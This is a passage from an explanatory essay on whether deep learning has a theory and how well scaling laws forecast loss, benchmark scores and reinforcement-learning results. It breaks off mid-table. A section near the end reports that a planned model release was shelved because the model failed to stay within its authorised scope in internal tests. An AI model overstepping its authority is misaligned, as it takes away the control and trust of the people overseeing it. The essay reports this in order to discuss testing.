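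The unsigned post *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017) argues that a wrong explanation matters even when the method works. Its writer had found theoretical problems in two other methods, and reviewers replied that the methods worked on real problems. In one case, people argued that the method must be correct because it had won a benchmark competition. The writer is happy to use methods without a theory but objects to weak evaluation. Researchers often try many versions, adjust the settings by hand and report the best result, so the evidence that a method works may be weaker than it looks. And if it works for a reason other than the one its inventors gave, researchers can't use that explanation to predict where it will fail.

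Batch normalisation resembles alchemy in that researchers repeated a doubtful theory as if it were established. But Ioffe and Szegedy published their method and their explanation of it, other researchers could test both on ordinary hardware, and the explanation lost much of its support within about three years. Alchemists who wrote in code had no comparable way of correcting one another.

### LeCun's reply

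In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun argues that new technologies normally come before the theory that explains them, and he doesn't claim that anyone understands deep learning. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics and the computer before computer science. His plausible explanation is that theorists prefer simple problems and won't take on a complicated one until it has practical importance, so somebody has to build the technology first.

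LeCun also thinks that demanding a theory too early does damage. Neural networks worked well in many situations in the 1990s, but nobody could prove that training them would end at a good solution. By LeCun's account, researchers then abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with better guarantees. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Insisting on theory did real harm in this case, although LeCun is not a neutral source, since he was one of the researchers whose work was ignored.

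Neither argument quite answers Rahimi, who hadn't asked anyone to stop using methods they couldn't explain. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, he grants that working alchemically speeds people up and fixes immediate problems. He wants experts to pass on what they know as simple experiments and simple theorems, so that newcomers can learn from small pieces instead of whole models. In the addendum, he and Recht add that the most important part of rigour is better experiments, not more mathematics. They want researchers to run controlled experiments that explain an effect, rather than try things until something beats the benchmark.

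The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* rightly points out that, although someone who needs the keys should look where they fell, someone who wants to understand the whole area can sensibly start with the part that is lit and work outwards.

LeCun's precedents show that a theory can follow a technology, but not that one will, partly because he picked technologies whose theory did arrive. They are also little help in predicting when a theory will arrive, which matters most for Rahimi's worry about healthcare and elections. People relied on steam engines for more than a century before Carnot published even the beginnings of a theory. If AI follows that precedent, people will depend on it long before anyone can explain it. The precedents therefore make the lack of a theory look less embarrassing, but they don't make AI products safer to rely on in the meantime.

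Good tests can partly make up for missing theory, as they did for propellers. According to Live Science, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed in 2018 that researchers run basic checks on a new method's results and delete its parts one at a time to see whether it still works. Deleting parts this way is called ablation, and companies such as Microsoft and Hugging Face now do it routinely, mostly to decide which design to keep. An ablation can show that a component helps without showing why, so builders have adopted much of Rahimi's procedure without always gaining the understanding he wanted.

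### The pieces of a theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious recent case that a theory is emerging, but they accept much of the charge of alchemy. They say that people still train neural networks with methods found largely by trial and error, that theory plays little role in daily practice, and that training and using large models "remains more alchemy than science". They call the emerging theory learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would predict totals and averages, such as the loss, without following every parameter. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the exact rule that updates the parameters and can record every number during training. Training is still hard to explain because billions of these numbers affect one another.

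Their evidence comes in five kinds, starting with simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by one number, *a*, and then by another, *b*. Suppose that the right answer is always *s* times the input. If *a* and *b* start out small and equal, and the network learns in very small steps, their product *p* changes like this:

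rate of change of *p* = 2*p*(*s* − *p*)

Learning is slow at first because *p* is small, then speeds up, and slows down again as *p* approaches *s*. The time for *p* to reach half of *s* is ln((*s* − *p*₀)/*p*₀)/(2*s*), where *p*₀ is the starting value. With *p*₀ = 0.01, this is about 0.75 units of time for *s* = 4 and 2.3 for *s* = 1, so the network learns the stronger relationship about three times as fast. Deep linear networks, which chain many such multiplications, can learn a set of relationships in this way, the strongest first. Realistic networks also often learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and the toy case gives a possible reason.

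Another kind of evidence comes from imagining networks of infinite width, where width is the number of units in a layer. Physicists do something similar when they derive the gas laws for an infinite number of particles and apply them to a real container. This approach showed that a very wide network can learn in two ways. In the "lazy" way, its internal parts hardly change, and many tiny adjustments add up to the right output. In the "rich" way, its internal parts reorganise themselves around patterns in the data. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of 200 units, which switches from rich to lazy when a single multiplier on its output is raised from 0.1 to 30. Large models need rich learning, which is harder to analyse mathematically.

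Simple measured laws are a further sign that there is something to explain. The best known, the scaling laws, relate the loss to compute, data and model size. Another concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning how strongly it curves in the direction where it curves most. If the loss curves like a bowl with sharpness *h*, each step of training with learning rate *r* multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − *r* × *h*. Training therefore approaches the bottom only if *h* is below 2/*r*, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1. At a sharpness of 19 the factor is −0.9, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends closer to it, while at 21 the factor is −1.1 and each step ends further away.

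When researchers trained several networks on all their data at once, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/*r* and then hovered there, although the older advice was to choose a learning rate that kept it well below this boundary. Theorists can now explain in some detail why it stops rising. The overshooting pushes the network towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. They have no comparable explanation for why the sharpness rises in realistic networks.

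Simon and colleagues also cite progress on separating hyperparameters from one another, which has had the clearest practical use. They add that very different networks often behave alike. For instance, image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If the result doesn't depend on the details, a theory may be able to ignore them. But claims that models converge on the same internal patterns depend heavily on how researchers measure similarity, so this evidence is weaker than it may look.

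Deep learning has regularities, and theorists can explain some of them in simple or idealised cases. Whether these explanations will combine into a broader theory is still mostly a matter of judgement, and Simon and colleagues may be more hopeful than an outsider because they work on the theory themselves.

### Carrying a learning rate from a small model to a large one

The separation of hyperparameters is a better test of whether theory matters, because it can replace some trial and error. Suppose a builder needs a learning rate for a model that is too expensive to train twice. If the network is set up in the standard way, the best rate found by trial on a small version will be too high for the full model, because the best rate falls as the network gets wider. The Maximal Update Parameterization, or muP, is a set of rules that corrects for the width, and it came out of the study of infinitely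 wide networks.

A single unit in the middle of a network of width *n* receives *n* numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight (one of the model's parameters) and adds up the results. The aim is to make this sum behave the same way whether *n* is small or large.

1. **Starting values.** Before training, the weights are random, and positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The sum therefore grows only with √*n*. If a typical weight has size 1/√*n*, the sum stays about the same at every width.
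2. **Size of the updates.** Training moves the weights in a coordinated direction, so the changes mostly add up instead of cancelling. Their combined effect grows with *n*, and each weight should therefore move by an amount proportional to 1/*n*. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the overall scale of the gradients, so with Adam the learning rate for these weights should itself be proportional to 1/*n*.
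3. **The output.** The weights in the last layer start smaller, at about 1/*n* instead of 1/√*n*. The network's output is then close to zero at first, and the inner layers have to change substantially to make it useful. This keeps a wide network in the rich way of learning.

In the general form that Simon and colleagues give, the builder writes the learning rate as

learning rate = η₀ × widthᶜ

where η₀ doesn't depend on the width and theory supplies the exponent *c*. For the inner weights under Adam, *c* is −1. Say that a builder tests a model of width 256 and finds that 0.004 works best. Then η₀ is 0.004 × 256 = 1.024, and a model of width 8,192 should use 1.024/8,192 = 0.000125. Copying the small model's rate without the correction would make the updates 32 times too large.

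If both models have the same number of layers, the small one has about 1/1,024 as many inner weights, because each layer connects *n* units to *n* others. Testing 20 learning rates on it, with the same amount of data, would take only about 2% of the compute of one full-sized run. The method has worked in practice. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers of different widths trained on a small collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the width increased with the standard set-up, but stayed almost constant with muP, which builds the correction into the set-up.

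This resembles Durand's step from model propellers to full-sized ones. MuP sets up a narrow and a wide network so that each unit changes by a similar amount. In both cases the builder uses theory to decide what to keep the same and experiments to find the remaining number. Builders who use muP know why the learning rate has to change and can calculate by how much, so the common claim that they have no idea why their methods work is false for this method.

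But muP covers only a fairly narrow part of the work. Someone still has to find the best learning rate for the small model by testing. The mathematics applies only as the width becomes infinite, and Simon and colleagues admit that it doesn't fully account for how well the rule works at realistic widths. Some researchers have found that a few summary measures of the network settle down quickly as it gets wider, which may explain why the rule works there. Others have extended the approach to the number of layers, which a builder needs for a ladder like Microsoft's, where larger models are deeper as well as wider. Modern models can also grow in other ways, such as in the number of experts or the length of text they handle at once, and the theory for combining all of these is incomplete.

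### Whether a fuller theory is possible

The simplest reason to doubt that a theory of neural networks will emerge is that capable people have worked on one for decades without success. Simon and colleagues reply that the most useful evidence is recent. Large, successful networks have existed for only a few years, experiments on them are quick, and far more physicists and mathematicians now study them. They add that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that the search is hopeless, but it gives no particular reason to expect success soon.

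Synced reports that during the dispute with Rahimi, LeCun suspected neural networks might not have simple theorems of their own, just as physicists have no exact general solution for the motion of three bodies under gravity or for the equations of fluid flow. Simon and colleagues use fluids to make the opposite point. Nobody can calculate the exact path of turbulent water in a pipe, but engineers can work out whether the flow will be turbulent from the water's speed, density and viscosity and the pipe's width. Their point that a theory can be useful without solving the whole problem seems right, and muP is a good example. But a successful theory of deep learning might then leave many of the questions that builders care about unanswered.

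Other critics say language models are far too complicated for a theory built on toy networks, or that a model's behaviour matters, not the mathematics of its parameters. Simon and colleagues agree that explaining a whole language model will take a long time. They expect "local theories" of particular components in the near term, and they think researchers will have to study models at several levels, much as physics, biology and psychology contribute to understanding people. Some critics want a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues reply that we need both.

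Another objection is that AI systems will soon work out the theory without us. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human experts and AI will make the important advances together. They also argue that people will need a theory they can understand to oversee AI systems, unless they are willing to trust those systems to police one another. The first reply is a forecast about AI capabilities and could easily be wrong, but the second doesn't depend on who discovers the theory.

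Most of the subject is still unexplained. Researchers can measure how the loss falls with more compute, but no theory can reliably predict the rate from the data and the architecture. They don't know why Adam and newer optimisers train language models better than simpler ones do. They use the word "feature" for whatever a network has learned to recognise, but have no agreed mathematical definition of it. They also have no good description of the structure in text or images that makes learning possible. Simon and colleagues list ten such problems and expect a theory to solve them within the next decade.

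Very small networks can be hard to explain too. The Alignment Research Center, which tries to understand models mathematically, describes in *AlgZoo* a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task with a known rule. Its researchers studied three of them closely and still don't fully understand the largest of the three. This work concerns what a trained network does, while learning mechanics mainly concerns how training proceeds, so progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other. But the difficulty of explaining such small networks makes a complete account of a model with a trillion parameters seem very far off.

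The theory also covers some stages of building a model better than others. The clearest results concern the kind of training used in pre-training, where the data is fixed and the loss is easy to define. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material, so the data changes as the model does. Simon and colleagues still list it as an open question whether solvable toy models can be usefully applied there. This gap matters more as developers rely more on the stages after pre-training.

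## What can be predicted before a model is trained

Rules such as muP help builders set up a large model but don't predict how good it will be. Builders forecast that by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending the curve to the large one. This method predicts the loss well and performance on the tasks people care about less well. Builders have no established way to use it to predict whether a model will stay within its instructions.

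### A formula for the loss

A common scaling law for pre-training is

L = E + A / Cᵃ

where *L* is the loss on text kept out of training and *C* is the training compute in FLOP. *E* is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes, because language is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model can't know whether "She ordered a cup of" will continue with "tea" or "coffee". *A* sets the size of the remaining, reducible part, and the exponent *a* sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Builders find all three numbers by fitting the curve to finished runs.

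Suppose that *E* is 1.82, *A* is 2,700 and *a* is 0.178. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a law to 240 training runs, and that law gives these values, with some rounding, if builders always choose the best model size for their compute. The last column of the table converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible part | Loss | Typical probability |
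|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.12 | 2.94 | 5.3% |
| 10²¹ | 0.49 | 2.31 | 9.9% |
| 10²³ | 0.22 | 2.04 | 13.0% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.10 | 1.92 | 14.7% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 100⁻⁰·¹⁷⁸, or 0.44. Going from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP therefore lowers the loss by 0.63, but going from 10²³ to 10²⁵ lowers it by only 0.12. A builder who had trained models only up to 10²¹ FLOP could use the formula to forecast the loss of a run 10,000 times larger.

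*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with roughly a ten-thousandth of its compute or less. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI used the law to predict the model's final loss on internal code kept out of training. The prediction was very accurate. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance would be, because OpenAI was reporting its own success, and on only one kind of text. But it still counts against the view that builders have no idea what a large run will produce.

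OpenAI had also worked to make the forecast possible by developing training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. A scaling law describes a particular training recipe, and it will fail if that recipe stops working at larger scales. Some of the predictability therefore comes from engineering.

### How the 2020 law led builders to make models too large

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made the idea famous in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found that loss fell smoothly with model size, data and compute over more than six orders of magnitude, while the shape of the network mattered little within a wide range. Their law for compute (C) made loss proportional to 1/C⁰·⁰⁵ with no irreducible term, so each doubling of compute lowered loss by about 3.4%.

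The exponent of 0.05 can describe the same data as the 0.178 used above. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares published studies and finds that nearly all get about 0.05 when they leave out the irreducible part of the loss, *E*. Fitting a law without *E* to the table's losses at 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP gives almost the same exponent, 0.052. Extended to 10²⁵ FLOP, this law predicts a loss of 1.43 instead of 1.92. The choice of formula therefore makes little difference within the measured range but a large one far outside it. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the loss would have to flatten out eventually, though they saw no sign of it in their data.

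Their more serious mistake was about how to use compute. With a fixed amount of compute, a builder can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to C⁰·⁷³, where C is compute, and the best amount of data grows only in proportion to C⁰·²⁷. By this estimate, a builder with 100 times more compute should make the model 29 times larger and use 3.5 times more text.

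*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict Kaplan's exponents, because the loss fell faster with more data than with more parameters. But Kaplan and colleagues measured each exponent with only that resource limited. Their advice on allocating compute came from a separate fit of how quickly models of different sizes learn, in which larger models needed fewer steps to reach a given loss.

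Builders mostly followed the advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Google DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, or between one and two tokens per parameter. The largest model of this kind had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even fewer tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these models were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. They trained more than 400 models and estimated in several ways how best to split compute between model size and data. In the most direct test, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of various sizes at each. At each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. They found from these minimums that model size and data should grow almost equally as compute increases. With 100 times more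 compute, the best model would be about 10 times larger and trained on about 10 times more text.

They checked this by training a large model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It clearly beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It also needed less compute per token to run, because it had fewer parameters.

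A law that separates model size *N* from the number of training tokens *D* shows where Gopher went wrong. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, again rounded, it is

L = 1.817 + 482 / N⁰·³⁴⁸ + 2,085 / D⁰·³⁶⁶

The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. For Gopher these are 0.050 and 0.131, so limited data raised its predicted loss far more than limited size did. For Chinchilla they are 0.081 and 0.075. Predicted loss falls only from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla, but the curve is so flat at this scale that a builder with the best split could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute.

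The formula also explains the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. According to the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute only if the two exponents differ. Here they are nearly equal, so the ratio stays nearly constant. However, the rule only covers how to get the lowest loss for a given training budget. Microsoft used far more tokens per parameter for MAI-Base-1. A company that expects many users has a good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it.

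Kaplan and colleagues got the split wrong even though their curves fitted well. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning rate, which normally falls over the planned length of a run. If a researcher plans a long run and reads off the loss halfway, the learning rate is still high, and the loss is worse than in a run planned to end there. Shorter runs therefore looked less effective than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of Kaplan's models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and that the relationship bends slightly at larger sizes.

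In 2024, Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's result and largely rejected the explanation based on the falling learning rate. They traced the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues had counted the last layer's compute, a warm-up period that was too long for small models, and settings that nobody had tuned separately for each model size. After correcting these, they got Hoffmann's split. Researchers had taken two years to find the error and two more to agree roughly on its cause. In the meantime, companies spent large training budgets on the wrong split because a few experimental details had changed the slope of a very smooth curve.

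### Errors in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake. Two of their methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio they used for Chinchilla, but their third, which fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data, implied about 70. They presented the three results as roughly consistent.

Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI couldn't get the original data, so they reconstructed most of it from a published figure by reading off each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got clearly different constants and a ratio of about 20, which agrees with the other two methods.

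One of the original researchers later confirmed that their program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the result so small that the fitting procedure stopped too early. The paper also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because the exponent applies to a number of around 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data penalty by about 13%.

The early stop also made the result look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, whereas Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirms that the reported interval was too narrow. It reads the data from the figure more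 exactly and gets an interval more than 40 times as wide. It also finds that the main conclusion holds, since the best estimate of the exponent is still about 0.50.

The episode reflects fairly well on the field. Hoffmann and colleagues published enough for outsiders to find the error, and they acknowledged it. They had also estimated the split in more than one way, so the faulty fit didn't lead them to train the wrong model. Still, many researchers used the faulty constants for two years, including in theoretical work meant to explain them.

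### Fits that agree on the data and disagree on the forecast

Correcting the program doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose a builder has only the two smallest runs in the table, with losses of 2.94 and 2.31. With suitable values of *A* and *a*, an irreducible loss of 1.82 fits both runs exactly, but so does one of 1.70. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the two curves predict losses of about 1.92 and 1.85. The difference in loss is small, but the second curve reaches 1.92 with less than a tenth of the compute the first one needs.

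Real fits use many more than two runs, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that the problem persists. They fitted Hoffmann's formula to four published sets of training runs using the standard program, which starts from thousands of guesses, improves each one and keeps the best. They then looked for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the program's result, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute required to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most and least optimistic curves.

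Some of this spread arises because the standard program's search often missed the best fit. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also built a method that is guaranteed to get as close to the best fit as the user wants. On artificial data, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. They call this the Rashomon effect, a statistical term for when several models fit the same data about equally well but lead to different conclusions.

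The two researchers went looking for extremes, so these figures overstate the error a builder should expect. They are also consistent with OpenAI's success in predicting GPT-4's loss, because on a flat curve even a poor estimate of compute can give a good estimate of the loss. Predictions of how much compute a company needs to reach a certain level are likely to be much less accurate.

### From loss to abilities

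Most people choose a model for what it can do rather than for its loss. By the formula above, Chinchilla and Gopher should differ in loss by only about 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. A small change in loss can therefore come with a large change in what a model can do, and it is hard to predict how large from the loss alone.

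The dispute over emergent abilities began with an extreme version of this. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for instance, smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, and the score then rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. If many abilities behave like this, small runs can't be used to predict them.

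Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump usually comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 10 tokens and counts only if all are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. When *p* is 50% the score is 0.1%, when *p* is 80% it is 11%, and when *p* is 95% it is 60%. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. They found that giving partial credit made many of the jumps disappear, and that more than 92% of the claimed cases on one large benchmark involved just two strict scoring methods.

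Their argument explains many of the jumps, and it means that a builder who tracks *p* may be able to predict an ability before it appears. The jumps still matter, because an all-or-nothing score often reflects what people need. Someone who wants a correct sum or a working program has no use for one that is 80% right.

The choice of score does not seem to explain every sudden improvement. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by their pre-training loss instead of their size. Loss predicted task performance well overall, but on some tasks the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain threshold, even when the researchers used smoother scores. A builder who knows the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to cross it. But builders may be unable to find the threshold if no existing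 model has crossed it. The researchers also warn that past trends may not hold for larger models.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict for a further reason, which Schaeffer and other colleagues described in 2024. The score depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a few particular wrong ones. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 15% to 35%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the right answer has become more probable. Pre-training loss only measures the probability of the text that actually came next, so it provides little information about the probabilities of the wrong answers.

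In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed existing data and found that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. In the others, performance jumped, got worse with scale, or followed no clear trend. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could change the trend completely. The 39% figure depends on which tasks they counted and how close a fit they required, so it isn't a universal rate.

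A model's average score across many tasks is easier to forecast than its score on a single task, because sudden jumps on different tasks come at different points and partly average out. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated performance across a tenfold increase in compute. His forecasts of the average score on a collection of hard tasks were off by about 6 percentage points, while his forecasts for individual tasks were off by about 18.

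OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4. It used smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate fairly accurately on most groups of problems in a set of programming exercises. But on a task that asks whether a bet was wise, regardless of whether it paid off, models had been getting worse as they grew. GPT-4 got nearly everything right, whereas extending the earlier results would have predicted a further decline.

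### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws for RL are newer and cover less. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) considered RL scaling "more art than science" when they began work on *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with each company publishing a recipe that suited its own model. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether RL results follow a curve.

They measured how often a model solved 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. Such a score can't exceed 100%, so they used an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

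score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / C)ᴮ)

*C* is the compute spent on RL, in GPU-hours. The start is the score before RL, and the ceiling is the score that the recipe would approach with unlimited compute. The midpoint is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. In the longest run, *B* was about 1.7, so the model would have made 76% of its possible gain at twice the midpoint and 98% at ten times the midpoint. More compute could then add only the remaining 2%, unless the builder changed the recipe.

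The team trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 hours, excluding the unsettled opening phase, and estimated a ceiling of 0.645. The second half of the run followed the curve closely, and the score levelled off near 0.65. Three shorter runs of the same recipe suggested that estimates of the ceiling vary by about 0.02 from run to run. The team also fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's training and correctly predicted its results up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

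The prediction again depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law of the kind builders use for pre-training, fitted to the same first half, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the team left out slightly more of the early data, the power law's ceiling fell from 1.0 to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed the same.

The curves also help researchers choose between recipes, because the method that leads early in training may have the lower ceiling. Larger batches, for instance, slowed learning at first but led to better results in the end. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculations with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding again had a large effect, but this time the team could measure it with runs much smaller than the final one.

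But Khatri and colleagues made a more modest prediction than OpenAI. They forecast the second half of a run from its first half, a factor of two in compute, and didn't show that one can predict a large model's ceiling from a small model. OpenAI forecast across a factor of about 10,000 and between different models. The curves of Khatri and colleagues also apply only to recipes that stay stable, and the team's original recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They tested the model on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Results on a separate mathematics competition improved steadily too, but the team left open how far the gains carry over to other kinds of task.

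Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, also found a trend that depended on circumstances. The best number of attempts for a model to make at each problem before it is updated rose predictably with compute, then stopped rising. The point where it stopped depended on the model, the amount of training data and the difficulty of the problems. They could find these trends only after making training stable, and the settings that kept it stable on easy problems made it unstable on hard ones. Someone training a new model on new problems would probably have to measure the curve again.

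The longest RL extrapolation comes from outside language models. In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, which covers agents that learn to play two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used small runs to fit laws for the best settings, the best model size and the final performance, then tested those laws with 10 and 100 times more compute.

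They needed an unusual measure of performance. The number of points an agent wins in these games doesn't rise smoothly, because the designers of a game decide what earns points and how many. When the team tried to extrapolate points, the forecasts were poor. They therefore compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels, counted which agent did better on each, and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. For Starpilot the fitted law was

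Elo = 241 × log₁₀(C) − 3,186

so every tenfold increase in compute should add 241 points.

At 100 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit, the predicted ratings were about 80 points too high in both games, so an agent as good as the forecast would have beaten the real one on about 61% of levels. The error looks larger when measured in compute, because the team's formulas predicted that agents could match the real ones' performance with less than half the compute. The forecast was still useful for such a large extrapolation, and the settings chosen with it produced an agent that more than doubled the previous best published score in Craftax, although that agent also learned from far more experience.

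Despite this success, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting such laws in every environment. In Craftax, a larger model was better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. They think the game's design explains this. Agents first learn to fight enemies, then discover that entering a dungeon earns more and stop fighting. An agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need extra capacity, so the smaller model benefits from seeing more of the game for the same compute. Anyone who fitted a law only to that range of compute would have drawn the wrong conclusion about model size. Language models trained on many kinds of task could plausibly go through similar phases, but two games are too little evidence to infer that they do.

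The Elo rating has the same drawback as the loss. It scales smoothly, but it only compares agents with one another, so a forecast of 1,392 points doesn't show what the agent will be able to do. Researchers in both pre-training and RL have succeeded at prediction partly by choosing quantities that are easy to predict, and these tend to be less closely related to what users want.

### Whether the finished model behaves as intended

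A company also wants its model to do what it is told and no more. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This is one case, known through press reports, and OpenAI may have had private forecasts of how the model would behave. But a company doesn't plan to publicly release a model that it expects to fail the company's own tests, so the result was probably at least partly a surprise. Even a developer with some of the most experience in forecasting loss can evidently finish training a model that misses its specification. None of the scaling laws above includes a term for whether a model stays within its authority, and it isn't obvious what smooth quantity could replace loss in predicting this. Rare failures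 are also hard to detect, since a model that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks may look perfect in a small test.

Tests caught the problem before the release, as they should in any engineering discipline. But testing a trained model is different from calculating before training that it will pass, and the company learns the test result only after it has paid for the training.

### Why a fitted law is not an explanation

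Builders can therefore forecast pre-training loss from runs that use thousands of times less compute, if they keep the recipe stable and the data similar. They can forecast average benchmark scores across a factor of about ten in compute, with moderate errors, but they often can't forecast scores on single tasks. For RL on language models, the best public evidence is for forecasting the later part of a run that has already started. The factor of 100 in the game experiments is encouraging, but those systems were much simpler.

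Even when these forecasts succeed, they don't explain why the loss falls as it does, and no theory yet supplies the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues noted that some of their constants have no "fundamental meaning" because they depend on how the text is cut into tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues did interpret their terms, taking *E* to be the unpredictability of natural text. But their fit put *E* at 1.69 and the corrected fit at 1.82, so a curve can match the data well without precisely determining the quantity it is supposed to measure.

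An explanation would help most in making predictions beyond the range of the data. Unlike Durand, builders have no physical argument for extending a loss curve, only the fact that the trend has held so far. That is good evidence that it will hold for the next step, and such extrapolations have been right over a surprisingly long range. But Kaplan's curves were just as smooth, and builders could not tell from them that the advice on model size was wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues discovered the error by running different experiments.

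## How builders search by trial and error

A scaling law forecasts how one recipe will perform with more compute, but builders still have to find better recipes. Theory rarely supplies them, so builders mostly try changes and keep those that work. Microsoft AI calls its procedure a "Hill-Climbing Machine" and presents it as a repeatable system for improving every part of model development. In hill climbing, a searcher makes a change, keeps it if the result is better, and starts again from there. This requires a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement, which is hard to get when the full-sized model is too expensive to train more than once or twice.

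### Measuring an improvement on the ladder

Microsoft does this on its ladder of increasingly large models. One round of the search goes roughly like this:

1. The team trains its current recipe, the baseline, at several sizes and fits a scaling law to the results.
2. It changes something and trains this candidate at several sizes too, with a fixed number of tokens per active parameter.
3. For each candidate model, it works out how much compute the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss.
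4. If the advantage persists as the models grow, the change becomes part of the baseline, and the next candidate has to beat that.

The third step produces a number called the efficiency gain. If the candidate reaches loss *L*′ with compute *C*′, then

efficiency gain = *f*⁻¹(*L*′) / *C*′

where *f* is the baseline's scaling law and *f*⁻¹ is the same law read backwards, from loss to compute.

Suppose the baseline's loss follows *L* = 1.5 + *C*⁻⁰·¹, where *C* is compute in some convenient unit. At *C* = 1, its loss is 2.50. A candidate trained with the same compute reaches 2.48. The baseline reaches 2.48 when *C*⁻⁰·¹ = 0.98, which gives *C* = 0.98⁻¹⁰ = 1.22. The efficiency gain is therefore 1.22, meaning the baseline needs 22% more compute to match the candidate. A value below 1 would mean the candidate is worse.

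The table continues the example with two larger candidate models, again with invented losses.

| Compute used | Baseline loss | Candidate loss | Compute the baseline would need | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
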